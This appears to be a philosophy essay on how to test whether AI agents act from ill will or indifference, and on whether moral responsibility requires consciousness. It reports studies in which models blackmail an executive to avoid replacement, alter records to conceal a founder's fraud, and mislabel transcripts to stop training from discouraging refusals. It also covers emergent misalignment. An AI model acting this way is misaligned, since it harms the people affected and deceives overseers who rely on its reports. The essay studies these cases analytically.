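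Some actions have several aims, none of which would be enough alone. The full definition therefore guarantees a set of outcomes together and requires that no smaller set would be enough, which excludes side effects.

A tester rarely knows what an agent values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the tester guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes course. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does what is best for it and changes course only for a strictly better result, conditions that language models meet only roughly.

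In one demonstration of the method, a user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin, so getting him medical help seems to have been an aim of its first answer. In another demonstration, the prompt told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but not if he had said "apple".

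A third demonstration shows how the test can give a wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had meant to teach him. But the added sentence also named the explosive, which may have made GPT-4 recognise what it was translating. A control sentence that names the explosive without saying that the user already knows how to make it would help separate these explanations.

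### Whether the agent noticed the harm

An agent that accepts a customer's loss doesn't count as intending the loss, and neither does an agent that never notices it. Telling the two apart requires evidence that the agent noticed the harm.

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, meaning harmful action by an agent in pursuit of its own goal, seemed to provide such evidence. The study gave models access to the emails of a fictional company whose plans conflicted with the model's goal or included replacing it, according to *I must delete the evidence* (2026). In one scenario, the emails also revealed that the executive in charge was having an affair. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that the study tested 16 models and found blackmail rates as high as 96 per cent. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reproduces typical reasoning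 from this scenario, in which the model calls its plan an ethical grey area that might count as blackmail, then goes ahead because it could not serve its goal if it were shut down. Written reasoning can mislead, but this model at least represented the ethical problem before it acted.

Other cases are less clear. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a founder is closing his company and wants his agent to send investors notices of how much they will receive. The files show that he transferred $35,000 to his own account, and that a lawyer said not to send the notices until she had approved the figure. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices and later removed the line recording the transfer, without mentioning fraud. In another, it recognised that the notice would understate what investors were owed and refused to send it. Across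 20 runs per model, GPT-5.5 altered company records in 13, DeepSeek V4 in all 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. These numbers do not rank the models fairly, because the researchers refined the scenario on only some of them.

GPT-5.5 could evidently recognise the fraud, but it may not have done so every time it helped. A tester could rerun the harmful conversations with one added sentence saying that the transfer was a payment the investors did not know about. If the agent then stops helping, it had probably missed the harm or its importance. If it still helps, it accepts the harm, at least when someone has pointed it out.

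### Raising the cost of sparing the victim

One way to measure how much an agent cares about a victim is to raise the cost of sparing her. A tester could gradually raise the price of the customer's purchase from 4 euros to 40,000 and record when the refund agent starts lying. An agent that lies to save 4 euros gives honesty almost no weight. The customer's loss also rises with the price, so the tester should vary her loss separately, for example by telling the agent that the retailer owes her a refund but the manufacturer will cover most of it.

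Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, varied both sides independently. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, in each of which the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could keep its goal only by doing the harm. In separate questions, they asked it which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe. From its answers they calculated an importance *G* for each goal and a severity *H* for each harm, then predicted its choices with

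*D* ≈ α + β_G *G* − β_H *H*

Here *D* is the score for the token that chooses harm minus the score for the token that refuses. The formula explained 56 per cent of the variation among conflicts not used to fit it, compared with 23 per cent for goals alone and 30 per cent for harms alone. The model was less willing to cause more severe harms, so it gave harm some weight, but a sufficiently important goal could outweigh the harm.

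A low rate of harm does not always indicate concern for the victim. Jaipersaud and Creager split it into two factors:

rate of harmful action = share of runs that settle the conflict × share of those that settle it harmfully

The model acted harmfully in 2.8 per cent of runs when it had to find the facts in a simulated mailbox, and in 45.3 per cent when the prompt stated the facts and the harmful option. But in 84 per cent of the mailbox runs, it never settled the conflict. It acted harmfully in about 17.5 per cent of the rest (0.028/0.16). Much of its apparent restraint in the mailbox was therefore an inability to settle the conflict.

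Raising the agent's own risk tests its prudence rather than its regard for others, since an agent may spare a customer only because someone might check. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* reports that harmful behaviour in three leading models fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the prompt stated a higher chance of an audit.

### Offering a harmless route

If an agent does harm only as a means, it should have less reason to do so when a harmless action would work as well. In the refund case, the tester could let the agent offer the customer a repair that she would like just as much and would cost the retailer nothing. If the agent still lies, it does not need the lie to save money.

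*Hofstadter-Mobius Loops* describes an experiment of this kind by Gomez, who gave agents in the blackmail scenario a channel for raising their concerns with someone outside it. Across ten models, the blackmail rate fell from 38.73 to 1.21 per cent. This counts against ill will, since an agent that wanted to hurt the executive could still have done so. It is weaker evidence against indifference, because an indifferent agent might use the channel if it is easier or more prominent. Making the channel slightly slower or less certain to work than blackmail would help distinguish care from indifference, since an agent that cares about the executive should accept some loss to its goal to spare him.

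Gomez also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 sometimes used sensitive information to pressure people when nothing threatened the models' goals or autonomy. Protecting a goal cannot explain that behaviour. It could come from either ill will or a habit of treating compromising information as something to use.

### Making the harm useless

A tester can also vary whether a harmful action would achieve its purpose, and see whether the model still takes it. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) independently varied twelve features of 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Whether a forbidden action, such as hiding a message from a chief executive, would have its intended effect made little difference to the models' behaviour. Conflict between the model's goals and people's goals had a larger effect, as did instructions to pursue a goal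 or to act independently. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive such behaviour, compared with more prominent features of the scenario. They caution that their cues about effectiveness were often subtle, and that they do not know whether the models believed the actions would work.

Lynch and colleagues found a much larger effect when they stated the consequence plainly. They asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In each transcript, that model had refused an order, for example to help run a mass surveillance system, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When they told the judge that training would use transcripts with this label to discourage such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label "compliant" in 85.6 per cent of 90 calls. When they told it that training would discourage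 whatever it labelled "compliant", the rate was 16.7 per cent. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 4.8 were 74.4 and 3.3 per cent.

In most of these calls, the judge apparently gave the false label to protect refusals it approved of. It deceived its operator, but partly out of what looks like concern for other people or for AI systems. Under Arpaly and Schroeder's principle, that concern would count in the judge's favour even if the deception was wrong. The rate of false labels alone would not distinguish this judge from one that lied to save effort.

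An agent that keeps harming someone after the harm has stopped being useful may still not bear her ill will. It may have missed the change or be following a habit. If a refund agent keeps lying about deadlines even when the manufacturer pays for every refund, the tester should give it a different way to hurt the customer, such as leaving out a voucher the retailer owes her. An agent that wants her to lose money will probably leave the voucher out, but one that only has a habit of misstating deadlines has no reason to.

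### Malicious characters inside a model

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to answer 6,000 programming requests with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice in other fields. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also had this effect. Since a reward is only a number and doesn't describe a malicious character, Wang and colleagues suggest that training draws on a character the model can already represent.

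They looked for that character with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Some reasoning models wrote that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona. In one case, further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely.

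Other traits, such as honesty, also affect how such a model behaves. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Shifting its internal activity toward honesty lowered the rate to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent, depending on the method.

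These experiments identify causes of malicious text, which observing behaviour alone cannot do, but they do not show that the models want anyone to suffer. *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses a definition of an "evil" persona that includes hatred and satisfaction from human pain, but a feature that produces text fitting this definition may not involve any satisfaction. On the functionalist theory of desire, an agent can want harm without feeling satisfaction, but it must pursue harm by whatever means it has. Wang and colleagues mainly tested answers to 44 questions, where the model gives up nothing by recommending a bank robbery. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. A stronger test would be to give a model with an active toxic persona some tools and a task, and see whether it sacrifices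 the task to hurt someone.

### Playing a part

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that role-play partly explains the blackmail results, with Claude treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falling back on what it had learned in its first stage of training about how AI systems behave in such stories. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training an experimental model on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's principles cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

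The name may also have had an effect because training had tied good behaviour to "Claude". In the 2025 study, models blackmailed more often when they treated the scenario as real in their reasoning, which is evidence against the version of the role-play theory in which they knowingly act in a fiction. But a model can also continue a story whose main character believes that everything is real. It would then be playing a part without treating the victim as fictional, so it would lack the excuse of an actor who believes that nobody will get hurt.

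Later Claude models rarely blackmail anyone in this scenario, and Kutasov and colleagues report a rate of zero for Claude Opus 4.5. Their training experiments help distinguish concern from a learned response to one kind of scenario. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining similar temptations, its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also included ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well and improved its behaviour on a wider assessment. The resulting disposition carried over from giving advice to using tools, so it looks more like concern than a habit of avoiding blackmail would.

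### Commitment to a norm

*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) proposes a more general test of whether an agent is committed to a norm. A committed agent changes its strategy when its constraints change, so that it still meets the norm as well as the new constraints allow. Constraints include anything about the agent that limits its performance, such as its memory or misleading text in its context. For example, the tester could take away the refund agent's access to the order database. An agent committed to giving correct dates would ask for the receipt or admit that it could not check. An agent that had only learned to copy dates from the database might make up a date.

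Commitments can have limits. One vegan eats meat when she is very hungry and nothing else is available, while another holds out until he is starving on a desert island. If *B*(*x*) is the set of constraints under which *x* stops doing its best to follow the norm, then *x* has a stronger commitment than *y* when *B*(*x*) is a proper subset of *B*(*y*). Two agents that stop under different constraints may not be comparable. Fleig-Goldstein also distinguishes a weak commitment from a strong commitment to a norm with exceptions. Someone who eats meat on the island but thinks it wrong might refrain if she had more willpower, while someone whose norm allows it would still eat the meat.

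The labelling experiment is a hard case for this proposal. When Lynch and colleagues let the judges decline to label a transcript, Mythos Preview's rate of false labels fell from 85.6 to 4.4 per cent, so it seems committed to honesty. But the Claude judges never chose the correct label when they could decline, which suggests a commitment to protecting refusals. Fleig-Goldstein could say that Mythos Preview has both commitments and that each has limits. We cannot tell from the data which is stronger, because declining serves both.

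To distinguish them, the tester could then tell the judge that training will also discourage the behaviour in any transcript the judge declines to label. If the judge returns to false labels, protecting refusals matters more to it than honesty. If it still declines or gives the correct label, honesty matters more.

The proposal also counts commitments that an agent has only as a means to something else. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a machine that recycles to fool people into trusting it has a limited commitment to recycling, which serves its larger commitment to deceiving them. This may accurately describe what the machine will reliably do, but quality of will depends on why the machine does it. If the refund agent tells customers the truth only because retailers replace dishonest agents, it could find clever ways to stay honest under many constraints and still not care about customers. The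 tester would have to make honesty useless to the agent and see whether it stayed honest.

### Separating the rival readings

A false refund date could come from ill will, indifference, role-play, incompetence or over-persistence, in which an agent gives some weight to the customer's interests but pushes its task further than anyone intended. The table gives, for each pair of explanations, a change to the refund case that would distinguish them.

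| Explanations | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Ill will or indifference | The manufacturer pays for the refund | Ill will: the agent still prefers to lie. Indifference: it has no reason to |
| Ill will or over-persistence | The retailer has met its cost target and ended the savings task | Ill will: the lies continue. Over-persistence: they become rarer |
| Ill will or role-play | The same facts appear without a character or dramatic story | Ill will: the lies continue. Role-play: they become rarer |
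| Ill will or incompetence | Some deadlines are open and others have passed | Ill will: errors hurt customers. Incompetence: errors go both ways |
| Indifference or over-persistence | The customer's loss grows, but the retailer's saving does not | Indifference: no change. Over-persistence: fewer lies |
| Indifference or role-play | Lying stops saving money, but the story stays the same | Indifference: fewer lies. Role-play: little change |
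| Indifference or incompetence | The agent's goal becomes paying more refunds | Indifference: false dates now favour customers. Incompetence: the same errors |
| Over-persistence or role-play | The agent gets a dull task with no characters | Over-persistence: it still oversteps. Role-play: it behaves normally |
| Over-persistence or incompetence | A note states the correct date just before the agent replies | Over-persistence: it may still lie. Incompetence: it corrects the date |
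| Role-play or incompetence | The tester asks for the date outside the story | Role-play: the correct date. Incompetence: the same error |

Incompetence is a poor explanation for the 2025 blackmail, because the models worked out what leverage they had and how to use it. Ill will does not fit well with the effect of Gomez's channel. Indifference, over-persistence and role-play all remain plausible, and more than one may apply to the same agent. For example, a model might slip into the role of a ruthless assistant because it gives the victim too little weight to stop itself. The existing results come from different models in different scenarios, so they cannot be combined to diagnose any one agent. A diagnosis would require testing the same agent with all of these changes.

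## Whether consciousness can be left open

Tests of the refund agent's motives might show that it lied because it gave no weight to the customer's loss, but they would not show whether it experiences anything. If a theory of responsibility needs only facts about an agent's motives and abilities, we can use it to decide whether the agent is responsible without settling whether it is conscious. That would be very useful, because nobody has a reliable test for experience in a machine.

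The main compatibilist definitions do not mention phenomenal consciousness, but they may require it indirectly. Perhaps only a being that has felt pain can recognise someone else's pain as a reason. And if a responsible agent is one that others can properly blame, perhaps blame makes sense only when its target can feel guilty. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, considers these the two strongest arguments that machines without experience cannot be responsible.

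### Building a moral agent without experience

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a team trying to build a robot that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. The team can give it any ability except phenomenal consciousness. Semler argues that the team could still succeed, because none of the four abilities at the core of moral agency requires phenomenal consciousness.

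On the standard view, intentional action is behaviour that beliefs, desires and intentions cause in the right way. These states need not involve feelings. For example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but the belief does not feel like anything. Thea can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. Some theories tie desire to pleasure, but Semler replies that any pleasure caused by satisfying a desire is separate from the desire. Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious, so the examples show only that a particular belief or desire need not involve a feeling. The claim that something with no experience at all could have beliefs and desires also requires a theory that defines them by what they do.

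A moral agent also needs moral concepts, which toddlers lack. On Semler's account, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways, for example by distinguishing a moral rule from a convention. People have two concepts of pain, one from feeling it and one they apply to others. A robot with only the second would still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects behaviour.

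The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions such as guilt. He compares an agent without them to a blind woman whose device tells her the frequency of the light from anything she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw, but not those that depend on how colours look, such as why blue seems calming. Semler answers that she still has the concept of red and can learn that blue calms people and why. Semler also argues that a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly as a human does but experiences nothing, would use the word "wrong" just as people do. This is a good reply to the claim that an agent without emotions must misuse the concept, but Rodogno could still say that an agent can use a concept correctly without fully grasping it.

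Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts: noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as a reason, and adjusting one's decisions to it. Suppose the quickest way home would lead Aleks to injure a bystander. He might notice the bystander but not treat the injury as a reason against taking that route. Feelings often help people with all three parts, but they can also mislead them. If we learned that feelings had played no part in someone's long series of careful moral decisions, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to moral reasons.

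Finally, a moral agent has to understand why things are wrong, and someone who only follows moral rules may not. Semler follows Alison Hills in holding that someone who understands why lying is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give that explanation in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about a new but similar case. These are all reasoning abilities. Critics reply that understanding also requires empathy, and point to psychopaths, who on one account can tell what others feel but do not share the feeling. Semler answers that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their problem may instead be a wider failure of self-control.

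### Motivation and "true" moral agency

An agent that understands morality might still have no motive to act on it. People often help others to feel good or to avoid guilt, but most philosophers reject the view that people act only for the sake of their own feelings. Semler argues that an agent without experience could still desire that others do well, and that it might have fewer selfish desires because satisfying them would bring it no pleasure.

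Another objection is that such an agent would not truly be a moral agent, because only conscious intentional actions count. Semler replies that the objector has to explain what makes these actions special, and may also have to accept that people are not moral agents when they act without conscious thought. But Semler elsewhere distinguishes having the capacity for moral agency from exercising it on a particular occasion. The objector can use this distinction to avoid the second consequence, by saying that a moral agent must be a conscious being even if many of its actions are not conscious.

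Semler concedes that no existing being understands morality without being conscious, so the argument is partly speculative. It also will not persuade people who already base responsibility on emotion, as Strawson and Shoemaker do. Anyone else who rejects it would need to say which ability the robot lacks.

### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021) answers that challenge in *Moral zombies* by arguing that the robot would lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and that nothing can understand moral reasons without it. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep promises and betray friends just as people do, but would feel no empathy or remorse. Véliz thinks we can conceive of such a creature but not conceive of it as a moral agent.

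Véliz follows David Hume in holding that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally, and adds that only feelings can make something matter. An AI system without feelings could assign a number to the importance of each of its "values", but none of them would matter to it. People deciding what to do imagine the consequences and flinch or smile at them, which Véliz compares to having a moral laboratory inside them. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave, because it has never felt pain.

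Some of Véliz's argument concerns the software of the time. She writes that one cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only reprogram it, and that a killer robot could never become a pacifist. Language models do change their answers in response to arguments, and some of the Claude models that Lynch and colleagues tested gave false labels to protect refusals they apparently approved of. Véliz also argues that a machine can only follow proxies for moral reasons. For example, a rule against making people cry would wrongly forbid vaccinating children. This is a fair warning about simple rules, but it cannot apply to a zombie, which by definition would vaccinate the children, so the case against the zombie has to rest on sentience alone.

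Véliz does not require an agent to have felt the same pain as its victim. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because she has some idea of what pain is like. Semler questions how much such limited experience can help. Mel's ordinary sadness does not tell her what depression is like, and a depressed friend could reasonably object if she said it did. Nobody can imagine how an octopus suffers, yet people understand that hurting one is wrong. In both cases, most of the understanding seems to come from thinking about the other's situation rather than remembering one's own feelings. Véliz can reply that Mel at least knows what feeling bad is like, and that otherwise the word "bad" would mean nothing to her.

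Psychopaths are a difficult case for both sides. They can feel pain but lack remorse, so sentience is clearly not enough for moral emotion. Véliz claims only that it is necessary, and cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. But all of these people feel some pain, so this is weak evidence about an agent that feels none and has learned about harm in another way.

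The refund case is also less favourable to Véliz than the case of the foot. The agent wronged the customer by deceiving her, and one can explain why the deception was wrong by citing her trust, her money and her right to decide for herself, without mentioning pain. Véliz would answer that trust and money matter only because someone can be better or worse off, and that an agent with no feelings cannot appreciate this.

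### Doing wrong without being responsible

Even if Véliz is right about responsibility, the agent may still have done something wrong. Semler's Oxford thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) distinguishes deontic moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from responsible moral agents, who can also be accountable for them. A deontic agent must have some moral concepts and be able to act intentionally. A responsible agent must also understand moral reasons and respond to them.

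Semler's examples include older children and Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, a man with a cognitive impairment who kills without meaning to and knows, to some extent, that he has done wrong. When a child punches a classmate, people call the punch wrong even when she is not there to hear it, so they are not just teaching her. One might object that such agents are merely less responsible. Semler replies that although responsibility comes in degrees, being open to this kind of judgment does not.

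The distinction gives a more exact account of responsibility gaps. If a bank manager puts a giraffe in charge of security and the giraffe takes the money, only the manager has done wrong, since the giraffe has no concept of stealing. If an official puts a child in charge of welfare benefits and the child distributes them unfairly, the child's decision is itself wrong, and nobody is fully responsible for that wrong. The refund agent's lie would leave the same kind of gap if the agent had intentions and moral concepts but no moral understanding.

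Semler doubts that current systems are even deontic agents. In a January 2025 thesis, Semler concludes that they lack the mental states that intentional action requires and have only minimal moral competence. This conclusion does not rely on their lack of consciousness, so better evidence about their aims and abilities could overturn it. Most of the experiments on agents described above are more recent than the thesis.

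Semler's requirement of moral understanding is also controversial. Semler denies that Huckleberry Finn deserves praise for protecting Jim, because Huck does not understand why it is right. Arpaly and Schroeder praise him for what he wants. If they are right, an agent can be praiseworthy or blameworthy with very little moral understanding, so it matters less whether such understanding requires feeling.

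### Blaming something that cannot feel guilty

Gudmunsen reports two arguments Kenneth Einar Himma gave in 2009 that moral agents must be conscious. The first is that deliberation is by definition conscious reasoning. This does little more than define the word "deliberation", since one can still ask whether weighing reasons without experience would be enough for responsibility. The second is that something without consciousness cannot be rewarded or punished, and so cannot be accountable. Sparrow's objection to the idea that weapons could be responsible rests on the same thought.

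Bernáth extends the point about punishment to blame, which he treats as a mild punishment that aims to make its target feel guilt or shame. Suppose you blame someone for treating you badly. She agrees that you have good reason to be angry, says she should have acted differently and promises to do better, but feels nothing. Bernáth expects you to wonder whether blaming her had any point, when you could simply have explained what she did wrong.

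Semler reaches the opposite verdict about almost the same character, a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. Semler sees no reason to deny that the zombie is responsible just because it does not know how being harmed feels. The two philosophers could agree about everything the wrongdoer does and understands, but they disagree about the purpose of blame. An agent without feelings may be a suitable target if the purpose is to get someone to acknowledge a wrong, repair it and change, but it cannot be one if the purpose is to make the wrongdoer feel bad.

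Jaap Hage argues that experience is irrelevant to responsibility because it has no physical effects. On this view, brain states produce human behaviour and the accompanying feelings change nothing, so they cannot justify holding people responsible but not machines. This conclusion does not follow, because even if pain caused nothing, whether a punishment hurts someone could still depend on whether they feel pain.

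### Access consciousness in a language model

Access consciousness is harder to leave out. Neil Levy argued in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) that a person is responsible for an action only if she is aware of the facts that give it its moral significance. By "aware" he means that the information is readily available to her for reasoning and guiding what she does, whether or not it feels like anything. One of his examples is Ken Parks, who drove to his parents-in-law's home in 1987 and killed his mother-in-law, apparently while sleepwalking. Parks could steer a car, but the information that guided his movements did not reach the values and plans that would normally have stopped him. The killing therefore did not express what he valued, and he could not adjust what he was doing in response to reasons he would have recognised when awake.

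This argument supports both main families of compatibilist theory, since one requires an action to respond to reasons and the other to express the agent's will. Semler also takes access consciousness to be plainly necessary for moral agency. With this requirement, one can still judge whether a machine is a moral agent, because access consciousness depends on what a system can do with information, which is testable.

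In the refund case, the relevant facts are that the deadline has not passed and that the customer will lose money if she believes it has. Having the order record in the agent's context is not enough, because many lines in a long context may have no effect on the answer. An internal representation of the facts is not enough either, because a model can contain information that it cannot report. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 usually failed to name the injected concept.

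A tester could pause the agent just before it writes to the customer and continue the conversation in three copies. The tester asks the first copy whether the deadline has passed, and the second whether a parcel posted tomorrow would arrive in time, which requires reasoning from the date. The third copy has to decide whether to print a return label. If the agent does well in all three, the date is available for report, reasoning and action.

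However, the questions may draw the agent's attention to a date it was not using. Evidence from the original conversation would avoid this problem. Suppose the agent gives the customer the false date and withholds a link to the page showing the real one, which it sends to other customers. It must be using the real date to keep the customer from discovering the lie, because an agent that had misread the date would have no reason to hide the page.

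### Companies as a test

People already seem to hold some things responsible that have no experience of their own, such as companies. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argued in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that a company can have states that serve the same function as guilt and indignation. On their account, a company can recognise that it has done wrong and treat this as a reason to make amends and change how it operates, without feeling anything. List argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018) that groups probably lack phenomenal consciousness. He still allows that they can be responsible, but he takes their lack of experience as a reason not to give their interests the same moral weight as a person's.

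Semler points out that this precedent is weaker than it seems, because companies have conscious members. A defender of the consciousness requirement can say that a group is responsible only because its members can feel and understand what it does. Semler therefore does not rely on groups, and aims to make room for moral agents that contain no consciousness at all.

To see what the members contribute, suppose the retailer gradually replaces its staff, managers and directors with language model agents that make the same decisions for the same stated reasons. If the members contributed by noticing complaints, weighing them and changing policy, the agents may do this equally well, and the company would be as responsible as before. If they contributed by being able to feel ashamed of what the company did, the agents may not be able to contribute this. The company would then become less responsible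 as people left, even though its conduct looked the same from outside. Either way, the company itself never felt anything, so the example counts against the view that a responsible agent must have experiences of its own.

### Can a condition be impossible to check?

Gudmunsen argues against a consciousness condition from the limits of what people can know. Critics had already argued that people never know whether anyone else is conscious, yet manage to judge who is a moral agent. Gudmunsen finds this too sceptical, since people have ample evidence that other humans are conscious, and restricts the argument to non-humans:

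1. People do not know whether non-humans are conscious.
2. Without this knowledge, their judgments about which non-humans are moral agents cannot depend on consciousness.
3. If those judgments cannot depend on it, moral agency has no consciousness condition that applies to non-humans.

Himma's answer to arguments of this type is that if moral agency requires consciousness and we cannot tell whether something is conscious, we are not justified in calling it a moral agent. Gudmunsen responds by imagining a planet where half of the watery stuff is H₂O and half is another compound, and where nobody can ever tell them apart. The inhabitants call both "water", and it would be odd to say that they are wrong half the time, so their word must refer to both. Similarly, Gudmunsen argues, "moral agent" cannot refer to a feature that nobody can detect.

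A defender of the condition can reply that people detect consciousness in other humans and built the concept around them. Gudmunsen calls this unjustifiably human-centred and compares it to keeping Newton's physics because it is easier to know about than quantum mechanics. But Newton's physics makes false predictions about very small things, whereas a consciousness condition only leaves some machines undecided. Conditions often leave hard cases undecided. Lying requires an intention to deceive, even though nobody may ever find out whether a long-dead merchant lied about his goods or made a mistake. Gudmunsen's argument works better as a reason to want a theory that can do without consciousness than as proof that the correct theory does.

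*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* sets aside the question of consciousness. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers because doing so is useful. The community can grant some of them without the others. A court can seize a ship to pay for the damage it caused when its owner is out of reach, and nobody thinks the ship is conscious. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it has experiences. A community could likewise let an AI system make contracts, and sanction it for breaking them, without giving it a vote or deciding whether it feels anything.

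The same work notes that people apply the idea of consciousness unevenly. The mere possibility that an AI system is conscious is enough to start a debate about whether it should have rights, but sceptics demand a proof that nobody could give before they accept that it can have responsibilities. The work also gives the example of a man who makes an AI system trained on his letters and diaries the executor of his estate. The qualities that matter in an executor are faithfulness to his wishes, competence and resistance to manipulation, and one can check all of these without knowing whether the system has experiences.

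These examples show that a community can hold something liable for harm without settling whether it is conscious. They do not show that it deserves blame, since a ship can be liable for a collision but cannot have wronged anyone. A pragmatist may reply that there are no facts about blame beyond what a community finds useful to do, but this leaves little room for saying that a community was mistaken when it blamed someone who had done nothing wrong.

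### Where consciousness returns

The table lists the premise that would make experience matter to each theory.

| Theory | Can it leave experience open? | Premise that would bring experience back |
|---|---|---|
| List on free will | Yes | Beliefs or desires require experience |
| Fischer and Ravizza on responsiveness | Yes | Only a being with feelings can recognise a moral reason |
| Fischer and Ravizza on ownership | Probably | Seeing oneself as the source of an action requires experience |
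| Arpaly and Schroeder on desire | Yes, on most theories of desire | Desires are dispositions to have feelings |
| Smith on judgment | Yes | Only a being with feelings can judge that something matters |
| Shoemaker on caring | Only if emotions need not involve feelings | An emotion must involve a feeling |

The answer also depends on which sense of responsibility is meant. Attributability depends least on experience. The refund agent's lie can reveal a disposition to deceive people for money, and customers can think badly of it whether or not the agent feels anything. Answerability requires that the agent's reasons be available to it and that it see the force of opposing reasons. The first condition concerns access, but Véliz would deny that an agent without feelings could see the force of a moral reason.

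Accountability may depend only partly on consciousness. An agent without experience might meet Shoemaker's condition by working out what the customer believes, wants and stands to lose, and so taking up her point of view. She could then reasonably demand that it admit the lie and reopen her claim. But if she wants it to feel guilt or concern for her, only an agent with experiences can do so. The agent also cannot deserve to suffer if it is incapable of suffering.

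Most of the dispute therefore depends on Véliz's premise that nobody can understand why harm matters without having felt something good or bad. If the premise is true, an agent without feelings fails Fischer and Ravizza's condition on moral reasons and Smith's on judgment, and the tests of reasons-responsiveness measure only an imitation of it. If the premise is false but Bernáth is right that blame aims at guilt, the agent can still act wrongly, show indifference and owe an explanation, and it is exempt only from the part of accountability that depends on feeling. Evidence that the agent had some kind of experience would not satisfy Véliz, because an agent could experience the text it reads without ever feeling pleasure or pain.

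## Blame and trust

When the customer in the refund case learns that the deadline had not passed, she can reproach the agent for deceiving her or report it to the retailer as she would a faulty ticket machine. Strawson described the attitudes behind these responses. Someone who takes the participant stance toward another person treats his good or ill will as important, and so sees him as a possible target of resentment, gratitude or forgiveness, while someone who takes the objective stance sees him as something to manage, cure or avoid. De Ruiter (2026), in *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, quotes Strawson's observation that one can fight or negotiate with a person one regards objectively, but cannot quarrel or reason with him.

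People usually take the objective stance toward those they exempt from blame. But Carty (2025) points out in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility* that Strawson also described mixtures of the two stances. Parents scold a child who is not yet fully responsible, and the scolding helps him become so. A therapist studies the causes of a patient's behaviour, but aims to make this detachment unnecessary. A developer who corrects a model during training is in a position somewhat like the parent's. The customer is not, because she wants her money back and has no part in the agent's training.

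Knowing how a system works does not reliably put people in the objective stance. De Ruiter interviewed eleven people who had a close relationship with an AI companion on Replika or ChatGPT, and found that they moved in and out of that stance. One woman was hurt by something her companion wrote, but did not press the button to replace it with another answer, because she felt she was speaking with someone. Another readily excused her companion for forgetting things, since its design made it forget, but did not excuse her husband. These people volunteered because their companions were important to them, so a retailer's customers may react differently.

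### Does the agent qualify for exemption?

Many philosophers accept that a person is morally responsible for a wrong if and only if she is an appropriate target of reactive attitudes for it. They disagree about whether her responsibility makes the attitudes appropriate or the other way around. Carty reports that Shoemaker compares blameworthiness to being funny. A joke is funny because it merits amusement, and a person is blameworthy because she merits anger. Even on this view, anger has to fit its target, so the customer's anger by itself would not make the agent blameworthy, just as one person's laughter does not make a bad joke funny.

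A strict Strawsonian will say that anger is never a fitting response to a machine that only imitates emotion. On this view, members of the moral community must be able to feel resentment and to recognise it in others as a demand for better treatment. A system without these capacities has no will that its actions could express, so it is exempt from blame however well it imitates them. If emotions involve feelings, applying this view requires settling whether the system is conscious.

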